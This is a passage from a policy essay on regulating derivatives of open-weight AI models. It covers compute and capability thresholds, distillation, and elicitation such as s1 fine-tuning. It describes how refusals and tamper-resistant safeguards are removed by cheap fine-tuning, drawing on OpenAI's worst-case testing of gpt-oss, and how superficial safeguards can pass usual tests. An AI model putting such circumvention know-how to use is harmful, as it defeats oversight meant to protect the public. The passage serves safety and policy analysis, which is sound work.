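Gaining access to a teacher without permission and publishing a student are separate acts. DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, then published students it had made from R1. Nobody misused an account, but the students are available to everyone. Meta also openly used distillation to train Muse Glimmer, which it released with open weights in August 2026, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Conversely, a laboratory could collect millions of a teacher's answers through false accounts and keep the resulting student on its own servers, and a ban on open release would not apply to it.

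Some American officials blurred the distinction between the two acts. MacCarthy says they suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but would require safety reviews for both open and closed models and outlaw those that failed.

Lawmakers have good reason to apply a release ban regardless of how the publisher gained access to the teacher. If the ban covered only students trained without permission, the teacher's owner could make a dangerous student legal by giving permission and block a harmless competitor by refusing it. Contract law and computer fraud rules are better suited to dealing with false accounts, because they apply whether or not the student is dangerous or publicly released.

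### A closed teacher whose owner forbade distillation

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it only through an API. Its terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do with some exceptions. A start-up buys answers through a reseller, uses them to train a student model with cumulative compute of 2×10²⁴ FLOP, and publishes the weights. If the release threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, publishing the weights is lawful unless the rule also counts the teacher's compute.

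If the rule does count it, the start-up is the obvious party to hold responsible, because it chose the data and decided to publish. The teacher's owner kept its weights private and had forbidden using the model this way. Holding the owner strictly liable would penalise it despite those precautions, and might encourage it to restrict honest customers.

The owner still has some control, because its servers process every request. The original RAISE Act took a moderate approach. It required a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer would test whether others could use its model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer also had to report unauthorised use within 72 hours if that use gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Harm caused by someone else counted against the developer only if the developer's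 own activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Under that standard, a company might be at fault for ignoring 16 million suspicious exchanges, but probably not for overlooking 5,000.

Contracts don't bind everyone involved. If the reseller's customer posts the answers as a public dataset, a developer who trains on them may never have agreed to the owner's terms. Suing over the text itself is also difficult, since US courts have refused copyright for works without a human author. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

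A release rule could instead require the student's publisher to name the teachers it knowingly used. The publisher usually can't find out how much compute went into training a closed teacher, so the regulator would have to keep a public list of models above the threshold for publishers to check before release. If a publisher deliberately left out a teacher, proving it would require access logs or traces of the teacher in the student's answers.

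## Capability thresholds and what later training can bring out

Under a capability threshold, the effect of a modification matters more than its size, so a model can cross the threshold after a few minutes of training or stay below it after a very long run. A published model can also cross the threshold years later with the same weights, if people find better ways to draw out its abilities. Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, which includes fine-tuning, better instructions, and software that lets the model use tools or reason for longer.

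### How much a little training can bring out

The best-known demonstration is the *s1* experiment of early 2025, in which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 problems. They started with 59,029 questions, dropped any that either of two Qwen models could answer, then chose problems from many subjects, favouring those that needed long reasoning. Fine-tuning the model on worked answers to these problems took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, that is about 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.001 per cent of the compute used to train the base model.

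Fine-tuning alone raised the number of problems the model solved in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 8 to 15 out of 30. The model solved two more when the researchers also used software to insert the word "Wait" whenever it was about to end its reasoning, which often led it to correct a mistake. Those two extra problems could be luck. Fine-tuning also improved results on larger tests. With both methods, the score on 500 other mathematics problems rose from 84.0 to 93.0 per cent.

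The "Wait" method didn't change any weights. If a law had set the threshold at 16 problems, the fine-tuned model would have been legal to publish, but it would have crossed the threshold as soon as someone wrote a few lines of software. A ban on releasing weights would not apply to that person, because they would not have published a derivative.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random gave much worse results than training on the chosen 1,000, and using all 59,000 gave little improvement. Nearly half of the worked answers were wrong, which suggests that the model was learning how to reason at length rather than learning the answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, Alibaba had published weights with that ability before anyone had a test that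 revealed it.

A much larger gain followed in 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier open model, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). This training was far beyond a hobbyist's means, but another company with enough chips could have started from the same K3 weights.

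### Two possible tests at release

A regulator could test what a model does as published, or what it could do after modifications that its developer should foresee.

Testing the model as published is cheaper than testing it after further training, and different testers should get similar results. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, and anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

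A modification test measures something closer to what the public receives. Tse and colleagues recommend this approach, Thinking Machines used it for its Inkling models, and California's unsuccessful bill SB 1047 contained a clause on capabilities that appear only after fine-tuning. The approach also fits what regulators generally care about, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) as foreseeable risk, capability and the likelihood of harm. The firm considers testing above a capability threshold easier to justify in law than a rule that depends on whether a model is open.

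The choice also affects small developers. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing would exempt them, according to Mishcon de Reya. If regulators tested only models as published, a group like the one behind *s1* could greatly improve someone else's model without having to test the result. A modification test of the base model might reveal that improvement in advance.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

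OpenAI ran a modification test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company accepted that assessing an open release should include testing the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for chip time, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. At the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, $1 million buys about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b and ten times the post-training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

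The team used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match. One round of training nearly eliminated refusals while preserving the model's general ability. The team then trained the model for each field and compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

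The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the human experts' baseline. The modified model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests but worse on the other three. In tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

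The hacking training improved gpt-oss very little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had not refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not raise its scores. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. OpenAI had also already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning, whereas the Qwen model in *s1* had little training in long reasoning. Outsiders can probably gain most by further training a model whose developer has done little to bring out its abilities.

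OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better, because they used limited training data and simple tools and did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. OpenAI was also assessing its own model.

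Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that other open models already did about as well on most of the biology tests. The researchers didn't fine-tune those models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But they also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could gradually bring open models to a high level of risk. An absolute legal threshold would eventually stop such a series, but one based only on comparisons with existing models would permit every release in it.

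As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release. They also pointed out that there is no standard procedure for doing this, so a developer can make a model look safe with superficial safeguards that hold up only in the usual tests.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 as Moonshot offered it. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

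One test required models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model at hacking. K3 was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

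K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so removing refusals would probably have added little. But the assessment reports no further training of the model, and K3.1 Pro arrived three months later. The two institutes' exploit test differs from Moonshot's, so the scores are not directly comparable. Still, a regulator who had approved K3 because it was well behind the best closed models in July would have had little warning from that finding of what further training of K3 achieved by October.

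### Data filtering and resistance to tampering

Developers can try to make dangerous modifications harder by training a finished model to resist tampering or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data.

Tamper-resistant training has performed poorly. Researchers usually measure an attack by its number of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once, typically after a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, attackers have repeatedly undone leading methods of safety training and "unlearning" (meant to erase knowledge) within dozens of steps. Developers of stronger defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

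Several hundred steps is very little training. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker OpenAI imagines could afford to run such an attack tens of thousands of times.

Protection from filtering training data can last longer, because fine-tuning can't bring out knowledge that the model never acquired. An attacker has to add that knowledge, which requires suitable data. Some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and one filtering method took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics, or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. A model with no knowledge of biological threats can still answer questions about them well if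 a user supplies a textbook or paper.

The effect of filtering training data depends heavily on how developers do it. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology.

Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning environments but kept general programming skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

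| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, and moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it. The released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. Much of what makes a model good at hacking seems to be ordinary programming skill and persistence, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which the value of filtering is uncertain, because attack and defence require much of the same knowledge.

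The comparison also covers only the model as released. Testing how durable the cuts are would require fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and measuring how much of the missing 9.5 points returned. A team with enough chips could also start from K3, whose weights remain available, and repeat the post-training with the hacking material included.

### Budgets and falling costs

No test can establish how capable future modifications could make a model. Testers try a few training methods and datasets, and an outsider may later find a better combination. A tester who trained the Qwen model in *s1* on 1,000 questions chosen at random could easily have concluded that it had much less potential than it did.

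If testers had an unlimited budget, every release would fail the test. With enough compute, they could overwrite every weight and turn any base model, or even a file of random numbers, into the equivalent of a new and dangerous model. The result would then give no information about the particular model being tested. The budget therefore has to be well below what it would take to reach the threshold from scratch.

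Even a fixed budget buys more each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same ability. If that continues, a budget B will be worth this much in today's terms after t years:

B × 6ᵗ

Suppose that training a model to the capability threshold from scratch takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and the test allows 10²⁴ FLOP for modifications. After one year, that budget would achieve as much as 6×10²⁴ FLOP does today, and after two years as much as 3.6×10²⁵. After about 2.6 years, it would be enough to reach the threshold without a base model. A test that allowed for three years of progress would therefore fail every model, as would a test with an unlimited budget. The sixfold yearly gain is an estimate for general ability, though, and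 fine-tuning for one dangerous skill might improve faster or more slowly.

At the same rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 2.8×10²³ in two years. A regulator could keep up by dividing a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by six every year, but after three years the threshold would be 4.6×10²² FLOP. That is less than the compute in the European Commission's worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters, so the threshold would cover many small developers. It makes more sense to use compute only to decide which models need a test.

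### What a definition must fix

A workable modification test has to specify the budget, the data, the skill of the people doing the modifying, and the period it covers.

The testing budget could be a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the threshold from scratch. In the example, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1 million, close to the lower end of what OpenAI assumed. To allow for a year of progress, testers could use six times as much compute. Extra compute is only a rough substitute for better methods, since no amount of it would have led a tester to insert the word "Wait". The rule should therefore also let testers use any publicly available software and tools. A developer whose own model cost less than the test would need an exemption or public help paying for it.

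The data should include everything an attacker could reasonably obtain: public documents, the answers of other models, and material that a few specialists could write in several months. It should also include the kinds of documents the developer filtered out, if they are available elsewhere. Otherwise the developer would get credit for removing information that an attacker could put back.

The law needs a standard of testing skill that doesn't depend on each developer's ability. If it only required developers to do their best, OpenAI would have to test its models with some of the strongest training methods in the world, while a less competent company could miss the same abilities and release its model. The standard might be testing by a professional team using published methods. A government institute or independent laboratory could do the testing when a developer lacks such a team.

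A period of one year seems about right. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the UK institute's finding that recent open models perform similarly to closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It warned that the newer figure does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in hacking ability. With progress this fast, a forecast about one base model soon goes out of date. If a model passes and someone later finds a way to bring it over the threshold, the original release should remain lawful, because the developer can't withdraw it. Anyone who then publishes a more dangerous derivative should have to meet the standard in force at the time.

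With these limits, most derivatives could also go without their own test. If a base model stayed below the threshold after testers had used 10²⁴ FLOP trying to make it dangerous, a derivative made with 10²⁰ FLOP is probably below it too. Its publisher could rely on the earlier result for the period that result covers, if the testers had tried the kind of data used to train the derivative. The compute allowance would have to include all training since the tested model, or each person in a chain of derivatives could use the whole amount again. Under this rule, the model in *s1* would not have needed a new test, but Composer 2, with about 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP of added training, would have needed one if Cursor had wanted to publish it.

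## Duties on the publisher of the derivative

The publisher is the most natural person to hold responsible for a derivative. They usually made the change themselves, they chose to release the result, and they can test it before anyone downloads it.

Hacker and Holweg write in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that if the AI Act's duties applied only to original developers, an organisation could fine-tune one of the most capable models on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result. The organisation would have no duties, and the original developer would have had no part in the fine-tuning. They propose that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and the modifier test the new version in its intended setting. If the new version then did something harmful, investigators could give the base model the same prompts to see whether the modification was to blame.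 That comparison is less conclusive for dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning may bring out abilities that were latent in the base model.

### Four kinds of publisher

A well-funded company can easily meet the duty. If Cursor decided to publish Composer 2, a $1 million test for dangerous abilities would add less than 6 per cent to the cost of the added training, which was an estimated 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, or about $18 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use. A company also has an address where a regulator can reach it and assets to pay a fine. If it obtains its base model under a commercial licence, the contract can allocate much of the risk. Orrick suggests terms that restrict which modifications the modifier may make and require it to cover any fine the original developer incurs because of the modifier's breach. Such terms don't suit open models, because the AI Act's open-source exemptions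 apply only if users may freely modify and distribute the model.

A university group is just as easy to find but can't afford the same test. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only about seven chip-hours to train *s1*. A duty that cost them $1 million would stop them from publishing the weights. They might publish their 1,000 examples and training code instead, and anyone with similar chips could then make the model in half an hour.

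An anonymous hobbyist can ignore the duty, because a regulator can't fine someone it can't identify. The hobbyist may also live in a country without such a rule, or fall outside the AI Act, which defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

A loose online collective has no budget and perhaps no member with the authority to order a test. One person collects the data, several lend chips and another uploads the file. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the consortium's coordinator, or else the consortium itself. That suits a research project with a lead institution, but in a loose group the coordinator might be whoever runs the chat server, who may never have touched the model. A release rule could instead place the duty on whoever controls the account that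 uploads the file, since that person can at least stop the release.

### Choosing which publishers to regulate

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how the EU and UK might deal with people who modify other developers' models. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's foundation model (a general model that people can adapt to many tasks). The definition is deliberately broad and includes people who only write software around a model. A release rule could leave them out because they publish no weights. Even without them the group is large, since Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models at the time, many of them apparently modified versions.

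Williams and colleagues compare three policies, which governments could combine:

- **Duties on downstream developers**, such as registration, testing and incident reports. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification. But the rules would extend to thousands of small developers, some of whom would give up or not comply, and there might be too few experts to carry out all the safety assessments.
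- **Duties on original developers** to guard against risky modifications. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but nobody can predict every modification.
- **No new regulation**, only voluntary guidance and clearer rules on negligence. Courts can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, but only after they happen, and the victim may be unable to prove that a modification caused the harm.

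The last policy is particularly weak for open releases, because a court can't recover the weights and an anonymous publisher will not pay damages.

If regulators choose direct duties, they need to decide which publishers to cover. An ideal criterion would track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. The table summarises the main criteria that Williams and colleagues assess.

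| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the developer | Selects those with the most resources | Has little to do with risk |
| Control of the weights | Selects those better able to reduce risks | Misses changes made through an API; may seem unfair to open models |
| Compute used for the change | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes; developers can stop just below the limit |
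| Amount of fine-tuning data | May track risk better than the type of change | Misses small datasets that remove safeguards |
| Subject of the data | Targets dangerous fields | Weapons-related biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Type of change | Easy to check | Ignores the extent of the change; developers can switch methods |
| Gain in ability | Tracks some risks well | Requires a test after the change |

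Under a release rule, a test based on control of the weights would not exclude any publisher, because everyone who publishes weights has them. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies might game a test based on the type of change. It suggests that, under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, a company might steer a model with text prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had made no substantial modification, even if the effect was the same.

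Williams and colleagues propose duties only for downstream developers who modify a model that the law already regulates. These developers would also have to have knowingly made significant changes to its safeguards, or have other reasons to believe that their modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a marked improvement in the model's abilities in a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. The compute threshold might start at 10 per cent of the one for original developers, or 10²⁴ FLOP if theirs is 10²⁵. Developers who met these conditions would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it, for instance with new safeguards.

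This test would need two changes to work for a release threshold. First, it would have to take the derivative itself into account, although Williams and colleagues want to reinforce the rules for powerful models without extending them to others. In the three-party case, company B would have no duties because company A's base model was below the limit, even though B's derivative was above it. Second, the test would have to rely less on new safeguards, which are a poor remedy for open weights because users can remove them.

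They don't recommend imposing these duties yet. They would start with rules for original developers and voluntary guidance, then add duties for downstream developers if modified models caused enough harm. So far they have found surprisingly few verifiable cases of such harm. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a company can withdraw a model, but much riskier for an open release.

### Certification of modified aircraft

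Williams and colleagues compare modified models with modified aircraft. In the US and EU, no aircraft can enter commercial service without a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. A company needs a supplemental type certificate to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel. It must test the change and document the effects on the whole aircraft. Regulators treat changes as minor if they don't appreciably affect things like weight, balance and strength. After a fundamental redesign, they may require a new type certificate.

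The comparison supports testing an adapter together with its base model and making the modifier responsible for the test. But a supplemental certificate builds on an earlier approval, which a base model below the release threshold may never have had. Minor changes are also harder to identify in a model than in an aircraft. Engineers can calculate what a winglet does to an aircraft's weight, but the size of a fine-tuning dataset is a poor guide to its effect, as *s1* showed.

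### What the publisher has to know

Under a cumulative compute threshold, publishers need to know how much compute went into the base model, but the AI Act doesn't guarantee that they can find out. According to the European Commission's FAQ, developers must record computing resources in their documentation for the authorities, but the list of what they must document for companies that build on the model doesn't mention compute. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt from producing either set of documentation, and those models are the most likely to be just below a threshold when someone else starts training them.

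Williams and colleagues recommend that original developers label versions clearly, suggest tests for modified models, and warn of modifications likely to increase risk. They cite American food additives, whose makers must print directions for safe use on the label. For a release threshold to work, original developers would also have to publish:

- the model's cumulative compute, how they estimated it, and which earlier models they used;
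- a digital fingerprint of the released file, so that publishers can confirm which model they have;
- the results of any capability test, including how much further training the testers tried and on what kinds of data;
- the subjects they filtered out of the training data.

Some of this information could help an attacker. Someone who reads a warning that a certain dataset makes the model good at designing pathogens could train the model on that dataset, and the developer of an open model can't show the warning only to trustworthy publishers. The developer could give the details to the regulator and publish only a summary, such as how much further training the model had undergone without crossing the threshold.

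### Undisclosed compute and false lineage

Even a careful publisher can be wrong about a base model. For example, a download page might give a model's training compute as 5×10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure is 9×10²⁴, because the uploader concealed that they had started from someone else's model. A publisher who adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP would believe the total is 7×10²⁴, when it is really 1.1×10²⁵. If the limit is 10²⁵, the release is unlawful.

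Under strict liability, the publisher is responsible regardless of what they knew. Prosecutors need to prove only that the total is above the threshold, and publishers have a strong reason to choose well-documented base models. But the rule would punish even someone who had checked all the available information, and it might deter careful people while anonymous ones kept publishing. Strict liability is easier to justify for compensating victims. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault.

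If the law punished only knowing breaches, a deceived publisher would escape punishment, but so would one who had deliberately asked no questions. Prosecutors would need something like a message from the publisher admitting that it knew the true total. This standard is suitable for prison sentences but too weak to make publishers investigate a model's history.

A duty to make a reasonable estimate is a better basis for fines. Publishers can usually find the number of parameters in the model's files, but the number of training tokens may be secret. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would have taken 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the limit, but 1.26×10²⁵ FLOP on 30 trillion tokens (about as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5), which is above it. The law would therefore need to set a default for missing information, such as the highest plausible figure,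 and let publishers ask the regulator for a ruling. The deceived publisher would have met the duty unless there was an obvious warning sign, such as the model performing far better than its stated compute would suggest.

Whatever the standard for penalties, the publisher should have to withdraw the upload once the true total is known, because the file is just as dangerous if someone lied to the publisher. The regulator could then announce the correct figure, so that later publishers couldn't claim they didn't know it.

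If a capability threshold exempts derivatives of tested models from tests of their own, a publisher can avoid testing by falsely naming a tested model as the base. A publisher who relies on someone else's claim about the base should have to check it, where possible, by comparing the file with the tested model.

### Release by several hands

The argument for regulating publishers assumes that the same person changed the model, released it and could have tested it, but these may be three different people. Suppose a trainer takes an open base model from 5×10²⁴ to 8×10²⁴ FLOP and lawfully publishes the result. Someone else privately merges it with a second derivative, made by adding 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP of training to the same base. If the base counts only once, the merged model's total is 1.05×10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the limit. A third person receives the merged model and uploads it.

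The trainer published only a lawful model. The person who merged the models made the unlawful one but didn't publish it. The uploader published it but may not know how it was made or how to test it.

The Commission's guidelines help identify the provider when one person acted for another. Someone who has a model developed for them and puts it on the market is its provider, so an uploader who ordered the merge would be responsible. A developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still the provider. But none of the Commission's examples covers strangers who pass a file along without an agreement.

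A release rule could hold the uploader responsible in every case, along with anyone who planned the release with them or gave them the weights expecting them to publish. This would cover the person who made the merge in most cases and spare the trainer. It would also prevent a company from giving a forbidden model to a penniless uploader and denying involvement. Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that if a developer moves restricted training into a subsidiary, responsibility should fall on whoever has economic authority over the work. The rule would need an exception for sharing weights in confidence, or developers couldn't send them to outside testers.

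### Constitutional objections to licensing

In the United States, a publisher who needed a licence to release weights could argue that the requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect a well-designed licensing scheme to survive such a challenge. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, so this is a sympathetic assessment.

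They argue that weights are probably not protected speech. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, an academic challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read and discuss, from object code, which only instructs a machine. Weights are more like object code, since nobody uses billions of numbers to express ideas to other people. Training algorithms are closer to source code and probably are protected. If that is right, the university group would have a stronger constitutional claim to publish its training code than its weights, and the government might be able to ban release of the weights but not the code.

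One objection is that a language model's function is hard to separate from expression, because the model exists to produce language. *Bernstein* also isn't binding nationally, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment applies.

In that case, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts allow such licensing schemes if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can seek judicial review, and the government has the burden of justifying a refusal. Prompt decisions would be difficult if each of the many thousands of derivatives needed a licence.

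The type of threshold affects how strictly a court reviews the scheme. A compute limit applies regardless of what a model outputs, so a court would probably consider it content-neutral. The government would need to show that the limit is substantially connected to an important interest, and courts have accepted ordinary interests such as highway safety. A test of whether a model can give instructions for making biological weapons may count as regulating content. The government would have to show that such a rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is much harder. A compute limit is a less precise measure of danger but may be easier to defend in court.

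Mark and Scher think a capability test could meet the stricter standard too. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The Court did not require proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. A model that helps terrorists make biological weapons is a fairly close parallel. They concede that some courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

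Critics might also argue that mandatory safety tests censor models indirectly. To pass, a publisher may have to retrain a model, and safety training can have side effects such as greater political bias. Mark and Scher reply that the tests are meant to prevent dangerous conduct, unlike the training that makes DeepSeek R1 refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They expect a better understanding of training to reduce the side effects, but that doesn't help a publisher who has to pass a test now. The objection is strongest when someone fine-tunes a model to express a political view, because that modification is a choice about what to communicate.

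A licensing scheme would also need an act of Congress, because no existing agency has clear authority to restrict the release of weights and courts no longer infer such major powers from vague statutes. The agency would normally have to offer a hearing before it revoked a licence, except in an emergency. For open weights, revocation could stop only further uploads by the publisher.

### The cost to people who add little risk

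Defenders of open models object that the costs of compliance would fall mostly on people who add little risk. A small publisher pays as much for a test as a large one and may decide not to publish, which would leave large companies with less competition. Even light duties add up across a large platform. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the AI Act's extra duties for systemic risk apply to only a small number of models, while the rules that apply most directly to most models shared on Hugging Face are those on documentation and labelling.

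The usual reply is that a high trigger exempts nearly everyone. The EU's one-third rule takes this approach. It fits a view that Pistillo and Villalobos described as generally accepted in early 2025, that fine-tuning seldom increases a model's general abilities much. If changes that use little compute rarely matter, regulators lose little by ignoring them.

The reply works well for a compute threshold, because a hobbyist who adds 10²⁰ FLOP can take a model over 10²⁵ FLOP only if the base was already within 10²⁰ FLOP of it.

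A compute trigger does not work for a capability threshold, because a change that takes little compute can be enough to cross the threshold. Training *s1* took about 1/40,000 of the 10²⁴ FLOP trigger implied by Williams and colleagues' proposal. Removing a model's refusals can take just as little compute. A trigger high enough to exempt hobbyists would therefore also exempt some of the changes that a capability threshold is meant to cover.

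Regulators could instead use a change in behaviour as the trigger. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat a modified model as new if its behaviour has changed enough, judged directly or by proxies. Hacker and Holweg would combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases risks. Both approaches are better suited to modifications that take little compute, but the publisher has to assess the model to find out whether the duty applies, which is much of the burden a high trigger was meant to avoid.

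The safeguards condition in Williams and colleagues' test is easier to apply, because people generally know whether they set out to remove a model's refusals. On its own, though, it could cover the makers of thousands of "uncensored" models, many of them too weak to be dangerous. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

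Under a release threshold, hobbyists who built on a tested base model would only have to name that model and confirm that they had stayed within the tested limits. If nobody has tested the base model, regulators can't exempt cheap derivatives without also exempting the few dangerous ones.

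## Duties on the original developer

If derivatives are to be exempt from testing, someone has to test the base model, and the company that trained it is the obvious candidate. California came closest to making original developers legally responsible for what other people do with their models. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and its rule on derivatives changed three times before the legislature passed the bill in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to CalMatters.

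### From every copy to a $10 million line

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning those that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or that performed similarly to such models. A derivative was any "modified or unmodified copy" of a model, or a model combined with other software. The main duties fell on the developer of a covered model that was not a derivative. If a company had taken an open model trained with 10²⁶ operations and trained it for another 10²⁷, the result would still have been a derivative, and the first developer would have kept the duties for a model that was mostly someone else's work.

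Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a biological weapon that causes mass casualties. This included abilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. The clause was an early form of modification test, but it set no budget or time limit, and the developer had to predict the result before the model existed. A developer that couldn't rule out such an ability could still train the model under a safety protocol, unless an unreasonable risk remained.

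An amendment to SB 1047 of 5 June ended the original developer's responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 per cent of the original compute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thought this fixed the bill's biggest problem. A developer that let others fine-tune its model also had to give them enough information to work out whether they had passed 25 per cent, which in practice meant disclosing its training compute.

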